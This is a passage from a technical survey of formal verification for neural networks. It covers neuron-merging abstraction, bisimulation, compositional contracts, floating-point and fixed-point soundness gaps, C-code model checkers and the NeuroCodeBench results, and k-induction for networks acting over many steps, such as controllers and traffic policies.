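Merging clearly helped with the harder properties. On robustness, it was much faster when it succeeded but solved 88 fewer queries than the version without merging, so running both side by side would be sensible. The final networks for the harder properties were larger on average than the originals, yet Marabou solved them faster, so the number of neurons alone cannot explain the gain.

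A later method, in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the closest earlier approach of this kind. It cut verification time by up to 86.3% with Marabou and up to 78% with another exact verifier, Planet.

More recent work uses merging to produce proofs and explanations. Elboher, Isac and colleagues, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), combine it with a version of Marabou that outputs a checkable proof along with its verdict. One proof establishes the property for the abstract network, and a second establishes that the abstract network covers the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses merging to find explanations, which are sets of input features that determine the network's decision even when the other features vary within a bound. If a set determines the merged network's decision, it also determines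 the original's, but the reverse need not be true.

In all of this work the final check is a solver query, so CEGAR supplements SMT-based verification rather than replacing it. Solvers also use abstraction and refinement internally. The LP relaxation in the first section allowed the toy network an output of 1.2, a spurious counterexample that no real input produces. Branch and bound refines the relaxation by fixing a ReLU's case, which removes the counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines the two approaches by using counterexamples to guide the branching. The most successful form of abstraction for networks thus simplifies the ReLUs and leaves the neurons in place.

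### Merging neurons that behave alike

Bisimulation shrinks a model by merging only states that behave exactly alike. Two states of a Kripke structure are bisimilar if they have the same labels and each can match every step of the other so that the two resulting states are also bisimilar. Merging them does not change the truth of any LTL or CTL formula.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies the idea to neurons. Two neurons in a layer may merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the layer before. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value v. If one neuron in the next layer receives them with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 2 and 2, both receive 4v and can merge too, provided their biases and activation functions match. The algorithm starts with all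 neurons of a layer in one group and splits groups until the condition holds, which gives the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce. It runs in polynomial time.

Prabhakar notes that many networks have few neurons to merge. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in tiny steps, so two sums of real-valued weights will almost never be exactly equal. Equal sums are more plausible in quantised networks, whose weights have only a few possible values.

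An approximate version allows biases and total weights to differ by δ, which introduces an error in the output. In a ReLU network, the bound on this error can grow in each layer by a factor of 2a, where a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. (The factor appears as 2/a in the theorem, but the proof gives 2a.) With 50 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 1 and seven layers of weights, a δ of one millionth gives an error bound of about a million. The actual error may be far smaller, but the formula can't be used to prove that. Prabhakar reports no experiments.

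Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, instead compute the error between two specific networks by working out which output differences can occur. If a small network's output differs from the large one's by at most e and never exceeds c − e, the large one's output never exceeds c. They used compressed networks in this way to speed up verification on the collision-avoidance benchmark.

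### Contracts between parts

Assume–guarantee reasoning divides a system into parts and checks each against a contract. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule: if one component satisfies a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the whole system satisfies P. Finding A is the hard part. In conventional model checking, programs can learn assumptions automatically, sometimes with the L* algorithm.

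The network can be one of the components. For collision avoidance, the contract might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. A network verifier can check this, but a separate proof must show that an aircraft following any advice that meets the contract avoids a collision. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses this division. Its specification language, Vehicle, translates a single contract into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and code for a theorem prover that handles the rest of the system.

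*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that cuts the network itself into parts. The contract at each cut is a range for every value that crosses it. Suppose a quick calculation shows that one value lies between −5 and 5, while sampled inputs produce only values between −2 and 2. CoVeNN might try the range −3.5 to 3.5 and use an ordinary verifier to try to prove it. If the verifier can only prove −4 to 4, CoVeNN uses that range for the next part.

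The tests covered 140 robustness properties of seven networks, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 with NeuralSAT as its verifier, while NeuralSAT alone proved 14. With α,β-CROWN, CoVeNN proved 59, while α,β-CROWN alone proved 11. Without the step that tightens the ranges, the NeuralSAT version proved 45. On the largest network, which has 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties.

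The gain comes mainly from using less memory, because the plain verifiers ran out of memory on most of the networks. On the smallest image classifier, which fitted in memory whole, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT each proved 11 properties. CoVeNN returns only "holds" or "unknown", so it never refutes a property.

Ranges make weak contracts because they do not record which values occur together. If the toy network f(x) = h₁ − h₂ is cut after its hidden layer, even the tightest ranges for h₁ and h₂ allow an output of 3, the same loose bound that interval arithmetic gave in the first section. The contract "h₁ is at most h₂" is enough to prove that the output stays at or below 1, but a program first has to find that relation, and a real layer has dozens or thousands of values that could be related.

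### Interpolation and IC3

Interpolation is one of two further techniques that prove a system stays safe in runs of any length. It starts from a solver's proof that no run of k steps reaches a bad state. From this proof, a program extracts a formula, called the interpolant, that is true of every state the system can reach in one step and false of every state that can lead to a bad state in the remaining steps. The program adds all states that satisfy the interpolant to the starting states and repeats the check. If the set of starting states stops growing, the system will always stay safe.

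IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), avoids long unrolled formulas. For each number of steps i, it keeps a list of constraints that all states reachable within i steps satisfy. When it finds a state that leads to a violation, it checks whether any state allowed one step earlier can lead to that state. If none can, it adds a constraint that excludes the state and as many similar ones as possible. The proof is complete when two successive lists describe the same set of states.

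Both techniques work best when short constraints on a few variables are enough to prove that the system cannot reach a bad state. nuXmv includes IC3, but IC3 doesn't help with a feed-forward classifier, which has no runs beyond a fixed length to rule out. Both techniques become relevant only when a network acts repeatedly on an environment.

Interpolants could still be useful between layers. In the toy network, "h₁ is at most h₂" is an interpolant because the hidden layer guarantees it and it rules out an output above 1. A solver that could extract such formulas from its proofs would produce the contracts that CoVeNN's ranges cannot express. In CoVeNN, "interpolation" only means choosing a range between a loose one and a tight one.

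### Symmetry and independent steps

Symmetry reduction relies on interchangeable components. The twenty independent crossings from the first section together have about 3.5 billion states. If the property does not depend on which crossing is which, only the number of crossings in each state matters, which leaves 231 combinations.

Networks have a similar-looking symmetry, but it relates different ways of writing down the same network. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. A layer of 50 neurons has 50! such arrangements, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Verification, however, concerns one network with fixed weights, and exchanging the *values* of two neurons while their weights stay in place generally changes the output.

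When two processes each take a step and neither step affects the other, partial-order reduction lets a model checker examine only one of the two orders. This doesn't help within a single network. The neurons in a layer are independent and can be calculated in any order, but verification models already calculate a whole layer, or the whole network, in one step, so there are no alternative orders to skip. The reduction could help when several programs or vehicles run at once, whether or not they contain networks.

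Neither reduction appears among the algorithms that *Model checking deep neural networks* lists for its twelve approaches, and neither do interpolation and IC3.

### Do networks lack the structure that these methods need?

The record may be mixed because circuits and programs have local connections and repeated parts, while networks do not. Before checking a circuit, a model checker can delete every variable that cannot influence the property. If the property concerns only one crossing out of twenty, this leaves three states. The 13,000 weights in a collision-avoidance network connect every neuron to every neuron in the previous layer. Each output therefore depends on all 300 hidden neurons, and the model checker cannot delete any of them.

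This explains why methods that need exact structure fail, but it doesn't rule out compressing networks. Leofante and colleagues describe machine-learning models as highly redundant in their parameters. On the robustness queries that merging solved, a third of the neurons was enough on average. But the redundancy is approximate and often depends on the query. In a small region around one input, many ReLUs stay active or stay inactive, so the network behaves much more simply there than overall. Over-approximation and tight bounds can use this kind of simplicity, unlike bisimulation and symmetry reduction.

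Some networks do have more regular connections. In a convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 filter, each neuron depends on 9 pixels, and all positions share the same 9 weights. A fully connected layer from a 28-by-28 image to another of the same size would have 614,656 weights. Leofante and colleagues urged tool builders to exploit this sharing, and Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) developed a form of abstraction refinement for convolutional networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*.

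The regularity has limits. The area a neuron depends on grows with each layer. After two layers it is 5 by 5 pixels, and after 14 it is the whole image for a neuron in the middle. Shared weights do not make the neurons interchangeable either, because neurons at different positions receive input from different pixels. Shifting the robustness region around a photograph produces a different region, so a result for one position does not carry over to the next.

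Pruning, which removes weights close to zero, also creates local connections. If it removes 90% of the weights between layers of 50 neurons, each neuron depends on about 5 neurons in the layer before and at most about 25 two layers back. It can depend on all 50 neurons three layers back. Removing whole neurons helps a verifier more directly, because it also removes their ReLUs, each of which could require a case split.

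## Can software model checkers verify the code that a network runs as?

Most of the methods so far treat a network as a function on exact numbers. In practice, a computer runs the network as a program that rounds most results and adds numbers in a particular order, so a proof about the exact function may not hold for the program. Software model checkers take programs as input, so they could in principle avoid this problem by checking the code itself.

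### How code departs from the mathematics

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format in machine learning, has a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits. The processor rounds the result of every operation to this format. Just above 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, the format contains only even numbers, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. The result is 1 if the program subtracts before it adds, or if it uses the 64-bit format. The order of operations can therefore change the result. A neuron with hundreds of inputs computes a long sum, and on parallel hardware the order of the additions can vary from one run to the next.

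Rounding can even change the basic shape of an activation function. SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1), a cheap substitute for the sigmoid curve, never decreases over the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two inputs for which the 32-bit version does decrease:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15.00000286 |
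| x + 1, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| x + 1, rounded | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, 32-bit | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Floating-point numbers between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart as those between 8 and 16. Adding 1 to the second input crosses the boundary at 16, so the processor has to round the denominator up while the numerator stays the same. This makes the quotient slightly too small.

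Small devices often use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed position for the binary point. In the format ⟨5, 3⟩, five bits hold the sign and the whole part, and three hold the fraction. The values run from −16 to 15.875 in steps of 1/8. If a program adds 1/8 to 15.875, the result overflows and wraps around to −16.

Fixed-point rounding can break a property without any overflow. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, use this network, whose output must be at least 2.7:

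f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. Truncating the inputs to six fractional bits gives 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is then 172/64 = 2.6875 (the paper prints 2.6867), which is too low. Rounding the inputs to the nearest 64th instead gives 48/64 and 32/64 and an output of 2.75, so the verdict in this example depends only on the rounding rule.

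### Proofs that fail after deployment

Many verifiers compute in floating point but still correctly bound the outputs the network would have in exact arithmetic, because they round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this rounding does not make the verifiers sound for the deployed network. If the deployed program may add its terms in any order, interval arithmetic that follows one order can miss results that another order produces.

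They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of additions on the machine that runs them. Every verifier they tested, including β-CROWN and the MILP tool of Tjeng and colleagues, wrongly certified some of these networks. More exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not help, because the deployed network does not compute exactly. Bound propagation would be sound if it followed the deployed program's precision, rounding and order of additions, but that order would have to be fixed and known.

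Szász and colleagues designed those networks to deceive, and the danger looks much smaller for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the top score and another score can change as the input changes. It declares an input robust within a distance ε if every such gap exceeds L · ε.

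Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search through the test images found none at the usual distances for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. Deliberately altering the weights produced false certificates at the usual distances too. The exact-number certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones.

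### From a C program to a solver query

CBMC and ESBMC are bounded model checkers for programs in the language C. To use one, an engineer writes or generates the network as C code and adds the property to it. Here is the toy network from the first section in slightly simplified notation, without the header lines:

```
int main() {
  float w[2] = {1, 2}, v[2] = {1, -1}, f = 0;
  float x = nondet_float();
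  assume(x >= -2 && x <= 3);
  for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
    float h = w[i] * x;
    if (h > 0) f = f + v[i] * h;
  }
  assert(f <= 1);
}
```

The function nondet_float() may return any 32-bit number. The assume statement discards every run in which its condition is false, and the assert statement is the requirement. Together they express the input–output property that if x is between −2 and 3, the output is at most 1.

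The model checker then works in four steps.

1. It unrolls the loop by copying its body, here twice, and checks that a third pass is impossible. If the number of passes is unknown, incremental bounded model checking raises the limit until it finds a violation or has unrolled every loop completely.
2. It renames the variables so that each receives a value only once. This is called static single assignment form. (The notation "c ? a : b" means a if c is true, and b otherwise.)

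```
h1 = 1 * x
f1 = h1 > 0 ? 0 + 1 * h1 : 0
h2 = 2 * x
f2 = h2 > 0 ? f1 + (-1) * h2 : f1
```

3. It adds the assumption and the negated requirement, "f2 is not at most 1", and translates everything into a formula over floating-point numbers or strings of bits. The formula describes each addition and multiplication exactly, including the rounding.
4. It passes the formula to a SAT or SMT solver. Any solution is a concrete input that violates the property in the code.

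This example has no solution. Doubling a number and computing x − 2x happen to be exact in this range, so the code behaves like the mathematical network. If the requirement were f >= -2, the solver could return x = 3, the counterexample from the first section.

Sena and colleagues describe the program as a transition system in which each state consists of the values of all variables and the current position in the code. For a feed-forward network, unrolling reduces this system to a single satisfiability query, as with FANNet. Unlike an ordinary SMT-based verifier, which treats numbers as reals, the model checker represents arithmetic at the level of bits. It can also find faults that a mathematical function cannot have, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Bit-level arithmetic makes the query larger, because a multiplication that takes one symbol in a formula over the reals can expand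 into thousands of constraints on individual bits.

### ESBMC on small networks

In *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (2019), Sena, Bessa and colleagues first applied ESBMC to networks for graphics processors. CUDA programs call library functions for matrix arithmetic, so the team wrote simplified versions of these functions, called operational models, and tested them against the originals. For networks that read letters from 5-by-5-pixel images, ESBMC produced 28 adversarial images.

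The paper describes this as verifying the actual implementation, which is an overstatement. The operational models add numbers in a fixed order, but a graphics processor may add them in a different order. The paper also notes that its search for adversarial images needs only the network's weights and biases and does not check the network's code.

The next version, which added fixed-point arithmetic, took a median of about 46 hours in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (Sena, Alves and colleagues, 2020). It found violations in 85.8% of 21 cases, which would be 18, although the paper elsewhere counts 19. Another kind of check took at most a minute. It measures how the neurons' values change between given images, so there is no unknown input to search for.

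By 2021 most checks finished in minutes. Sena and colleagues now worked with sequential C code and left CUDA for later. They also measured which of the usual software-checking techniques help with networks.

| Technique | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expression simplification | shortens the formula with algebraic rules | essential: without it, no check finished within 128 GB of memory |
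| Interval analysis | works out a range for every variable and adds it as an assume statement | up to about 100 times faster if the property holds, no clear gain if it fails |
| Slicing | deletes code that cannot affect the assertion | small gain |
| Constant propagation | replaces variables whose values are known | none |
| Incremental solving | keeps what the solver has learned for later queries | none |

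Slicing helps little because almost every neuron in a fully connected network influences the output. Constant propagation does not help because every input may vary. Interval analysis helps by ruling out one of a ReLU's two cases in advance, as the tight bounds of Tjeng and colleagues do. A separate program, Frama-C, supplied the useful ranges because ESBMC's own analysis covered only integer variables.

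ESBMC also regroups long sums to make the formula smaller. This is harmless with fixed-point numbers, because adding them never rounds, but it could change the result of a floating-point program. Two fixed-point versions of the code that added the terms in different orders gave the same verdicts, apart from one timeout. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get guarantees that still hold after deployment.

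#### Curved activation functions

Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent are hard for solvers, so Sena and colleagues replaced them with lookup tables. On an interval of length L where the function's slope never exceeds λ, a table with N evenly spaced entries has an error of at most ε if

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

Because the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, a lookup table covering −20 to 20 with an error of 0.01 needs 1 + 40 · 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries. The proof applies directly to a device that uses the same table, but if the device computes the sigmoid itself, the table is one more difference between the model and the code.

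The resolution of the table limited which properties ESBMC could decide. The tests used two networks, one that classifies iris flowers, with layers of 4, 7 and 3 units, and one that recognises vowels, with layers of 25, 10, 4 and 5 units. Each property was a robustness requirement, checked at word lengths of 8, 16 and 32 bits. With inputs to the table rounded to two decimal places, 94 of the 156 properties held and 62 failed. One verdict was different with one decimal place. With three, ESBMC timed out on all 62 properties that had failed and on four that had held. All counterexamples found at two decimal places also worked on a version of the network without tables.

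#### How many bits does a network need?

A property proved for one word length may fail at another. One vowel property, for the letter A, held with 7 to 13 bits. It failed at almost every longer length, and the other checks timed out. A property for the letter U failed with 9 and 11 bits and held at every other length. Sena and colleagues suggest that such properties are close to the limit of the network's robustness, so a tiny numerical change can reverse the result.

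With 6 bits, all 27 flower properties held, but this is weak evidence of quality. The format needs all 6 bits for the sign and the whole part, leaving none for fractions. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so it can only be 0 or 1, and the network has at most 16 possible combinations of input values. With 7 bits, 8 of the 27 properties failed.

The paper's largest test used property 1 of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500. ESBMC proved it for all 45 networks, while Marabou timed out on 13. FANNet+ had finished none of them in tests by Naseer and colleagues. But ESBMC and Marabou checked different versions of the networks. ESBMC's version used 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 28 bits for the sign and whole part, to prevent overflow. That leaves four bits for the fraction, so every weight becomes a multiple of 1/16, while Marabou's version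 kept the exact weights. ESBMC's result therefore gives little evidence about the floating-point networks, and the paper's claim that it covers the code an aircraft would run is true only if the aircraft uses this coarse format.

### NeuroCodeBench: 912 programs with known answers

Manino and colleagues built a much broader test, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, with 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 of the programs and fails in 462. Eight software verifiers each had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program, and ran with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024, the field's annual competition. The researchers also develop ESBMC, but say they made no changes to it for the study.

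| Verifier | Correct "holds" | Correct "fails" | Wrong "holds" | Wrong "fails" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

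On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. CBMC solved the most programs (371), but 121 of the 426 violations it reported were false alarms. False alarms waste engineers' time, but PeSCo's errors are more dangerous because 10 of the 34 programs it declared safe contain a violation.

Many false alarms come from the C mathematical library. The C standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as exp and tanh to each implementation, and CBMC often lets such a call return any number, or any number in a plausible range, so it reports violations that no real library would produce. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code of a real library, MUSL, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354. ESBMC got slightly worse, with 147 correct verdicts and 3 false alarms,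 perhaps because it had more code to analyse.

The library does not explain all of CBMC's false alarms, because 24 of them were on ReLU networks that do not need its functions. Running the code on the reported inputs did not reproduce the violations. The scoring compares only verdicts, so some of CBMC's 305 correct "fail" verdicts could also rest on counterexamples that do not reproduce a violation.

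#### From one layer to a whole network

| Programs | Number | Source of the known answer | CBMC correct (wrong) | ESBMC correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | construction | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | testing every input | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | testing every input | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | construction | 55 | 16 |
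| ReLU networks that encode a SAT problem | 96 | construction | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | testing every input | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks (recurrent, for correcting errors) | 80 | construction | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 296 | earlier verifiers | 80 | 0 |
| Probability-density networks | 35 | earlier verifiers | 0 | 0 |

On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the programs with a single layer, but less than 10% of each group of whole networks. The single layers have only 2 to 10 values. Among the networks with a known Lipschitz constant, 10 of ESBMC's 16 successes were on networks with layers only four units wide. On wider ones, ESBMC found some violations but proved nothing. CBMC was the only verifier to solve any of the reinforcement-learning controllers, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units.

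These results look much worse than ESBMC's 45 proofs on the collision-avoidance networks, but the conditions were different. In 2021 ESBMC ran without a time limit, on fixed-point code to which Frama-C had added ranges. The benchmark uses floating-point code without those ranges and has a 15-minute time limit.

Some verifiers failed for reasons other than the size of the problem. 2LS stops as soon as it reaches a mathematical function it does not support, and CPAChecker stopped at an ordinary C function for filling memory. Almost a third of the runs without a verdict ended within seconds, as did nearly all the runs with a wrong verdict.

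#### Can the known answers be trusted?

A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to test them all. Manino and colleagues tested every value for the mathematical functions, the activation functions and the polynomial networks. The results still depend on the library rounding correctly, which the C standard does not guarantee.

For other groups, the answer follows from how the program was designed. For example, to make a ReLU network that violates its property, the researchers first choose a solution and then write a SAT formula that it satisfies. The network encodes this formula, and the solution becomes the counterexample.

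Some of these arguments depend on real-number arithmetic. The answers for the Hopfield networks rely on the assumption that raising an input never lowers an output, so that two extreme inputs give the range of the outputs. Half of these networks use SoftSign, and the researchers' own example shows that it lacks this property in 32-bit code. An output could therefore conceivably violate the stated bounds in its last digit if those bounds leave no margin.

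The last two groups come from the competition for neural network verifiers, whose tools reason about exact numbers. The researchers ran the known counterexamples on the C code and removed 2 of 208 programs because none of their counterexamples worked. They had no such test for the 125 programs in which the property is supposed to hold, so they relied on the earlier verifiers' answers. This has not distorted the scores so far, because no verifier contradicted the expected answer in either group.

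#### A bug that looked like progress

Known answers were useful for testing ESBMC itself. Manino and colleagues ran the ESBMC version from each SV-COMP since 2018 on the same 912 programs.

| Version | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

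ESBMC's correct verdicts doubled in 2022, but its wrong verdicts nearly tripled, from 115 to 315. Of the 584 programs that the 2022 version declared safe, 234 were unsafe. Its developers traced the increase in wrong verdicts to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for extending bounded proofs to runs of any length. Nobody noticed the fault until 2023, when the first NeuroCodeBench compared ESBMC's verdicts with known answers. On safe programs alone, the 2022 version would have looked like the best ever, with 350 correct verdicts, because a verifier that returns "safe" too readily will be right about many of them.

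The first benchmark then became part of SV-COMP 2024, and developers of several tools corrected errors before the competition. The second edition was added in 2026 and has had a smaller effect. ESBMC gave half as many correct verdicts in 2026 as in 2025, but its wrong verdicts fell from ten to zero. It timed out on all 798 programs that it left undecided in 2026.

### Bounding the rounding instead of modelling every bit

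Manino and colleagues want to bring branch and bound and linear bounds, the methods of the leading network verifiers, into software verification. For robustness, Murray already accounts for rounding without a formula over individual bits. The method uses the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and separately calculates how far the floating-point outputs can stray from the exact ones anywhere within distance ε of the input. An input counts as robust only if the gap between its scores covers both L · ε and this deviation.

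The stricter test takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted. It also rejects a few valid certificates, and more on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but measuring the network before deployment recovers most of those. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not. The theory excludes sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, because computing them introduces further rounding, and it does not cover array errors or other faults in the surrounding code.

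## How is a network checked when it acts over many steps?

The code in the last section ran a network once per input. A controller runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. Even if each output is sensible on its own and small input errors do not change it, the sequence of outputs can still drive the system into a bad state.

### Sensible corrections that end in a ditch

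Take a small vehicle whose position x is its distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with positive numbers to the right. A ditch begins beyond x = 2. At each step, a network with two ReLUs computes a sideways correction u, and the vehicle moves by that amount:

u = 2.5·ReLU(−x) − 2.5·ReLU(x), x′ = x + u

The network steers the vehicle towards the centre from either side. It still does so at x = 1 under any measurement error below one metre. An ordinary network verifier can prove both facts. But the corrections are too strong, because together the two equations give x′ = −1.5x. A vehicle that starts at x = 1 moves to −1.5 and then to 2.25, which is in the ditch.

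To catch this, the model has to include the environment. The closed loop is a transition system whose states are the states s of the environment. It has a step from s to s′ if s′ is a possible response of the environment to the action N(s) that the network N picks. The bounded formula for k steps is

I(s₀) ∧ a₀ = N(s₀) ∧ E(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ aₖ₋₁ = N(sₖ₋₁) ∧ E(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ)

where I describes the starting states, E the environment's responses and B the bad states. It contains k copies of the network, all with the same weights.

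Suppose the vehicle starts anywhere from −1 to 1. For k = 1, x₁ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so it cannot exceed 2 and the formula has no solution. For k = 2, x₂ = 2.25·x₀, which exceeds 2 whenever x₀ is above 0.889, and a solver could return x₀ = 1. Each step adds another copy of the network, so a network with 300 ReLUs becomes a problem with 3,000 ReLUs over ten steps.

### A pole on a cart

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues built such a formula for a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A network with two hidden layers sets the force on the cart every 20 milliseconds.

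The network uses exponential functions and the laws of motion use sines and cosines, which most SMT solvers cannot handle. The team therefore used iSAT3, which keeps a range for every variable and narrows these ranges until one is empty or all are very small. An empty range proves there is no solution. If all the ranges are very small, they may or may not contain a solution, so some answers are inconclusive.

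The plain translation needed over 400 constraints to describe the motion in a single step, and the solver soon failed. Scheibler and colleagues then added five functions to iSAT3 that compute the ranges of the next state and of the force directly, without exposing the intermediate values. Each check was limited to 900 seconds and 8 GB of memory.

| Encoding | Simple property | Harder property |
|---|---|---|
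| Plain constraints | 3 steps in 660 s, time-out at 4 | 2 steps in 78 s, time-out at 3 |
| Added functions | 500 steps in 75 s | 10 steps in 1.7 s, the most tried |

Checking the simple property mainly requires working forwards from a range of starting states. Checking the harder one, whether the system can reach a particular set of states, also requires working backwards through the network's nested exponentials. In physical time, 500 steps are ten seconds and 10 steps are a fifth of a second. The ranges widen with every operation, so the 500-step check required numbers with 1,024 significant bits. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that the method handles only short runs and very basic properties. They report running times but not whether the controller keeps the pole up.

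### From "not within k steps" to "never"

Suppose retraining weakens the vehicle's correction on the right side:

u = 2.5·ReLU(−x) − 1.5·ReLU(x)

Now x′ is −1.5x to the left of the centre and −0.5x to the right. From −1, the vehicle moves to 1.5, −0.75, 1.125 and so on, each swing smaller than the last. Bounded model checking finds no violation for any k, but each result covers only the first k steps.

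The k-induction method adds a second query, in which the run may begin in any state. The solver looks for k safe states in a row followed by a bad one. If no such sequence exists and the first k states of every real run are safe, no run ever reaches a bad state, because the first bad state would have to come right after k safe ones.

For k = 1, the solver finds the step from x = −2 to x = 3. The vehicle can never reach −2, but the query does not exclude that position. For k = 2, the solver needs two safe positions followed by the ditch. The vehicle can only land in the ditch from a position below −4/3. To be left of the centre, it must have come from a safe position on the right, and the correction from there takes it no further than −1, so the query has no solution. The first two positions of every real run are also safe, since x₀ is at most 1 and x₁ at most 1.5. Two copies of the network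 are therefore enough to prove that the vehicle never lands in the ditch, however long the run.

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The condition "x is at most 2" holds in every real run, but it is not inductive because −2 satisfies it but leads to 3. The condition "x is between −1 and 2" is inductive. Positions from −1 to 0 lead to positions from 0 to 1.5, and positions from 0 to 2 lead to positions from −1 to 0. This condition also excludes the ditch, so a solver can complete the proof with one copy of the network. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it in every case. Interpolation and IC3 automate the search for circuits and programs.

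### Learned policies that manage internet traffic

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, applied bounded model checking to three policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data, Pensieve picks the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a cluster of machines. Their program, whiRL, found violations but could prove little about long runs. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added k-induction to whiRL. The new version uses Marabou to solve the queries and alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k each time, until it finds a violation, proves there is none, or runs out of time.

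Aurora's network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The 30 inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten decisions, so consecutive inputs share nine of the ten records. Adding this overlap to the formula greatly reduces the solver's search space.

The first property, that Aurora eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent, is a liveness property. A violation would be an infinite run without an increase, which would contain stretches of every length without one. Proving that every k consecutive states include an increase, for some k, therefore rules out a violation. An SMT-based network verifier proved this for k = 2 within seconds, using a query about two copies of the network. The matching property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, needed k = 5 and about 4.5 hours. The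 proofs also show that at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate under excellent conditions, and at least one of any five lowers it under poor conditions.

The other two case studies depend less on time. For Pensieve, Amir and colleagues proved in about 20 minutes that the policy reacts properly to slow downloads, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to arrive. They describe the property as lowering the resolution, but the formula in their appendix requires only that the network not prefer the highest resolution. The proof used k = 1, so the formula contains a single state and the property appears to be an ordinary input–output property.

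A proof for DeepRM shows that, with a queue of identical jobs, the network always scores starting the second job above waiting, however busy the machines are. The earlier study had found cases in which the policy failed to wait although no machine was free. The proof, which again concerns a single decision, shows that those cases were not exceptions.

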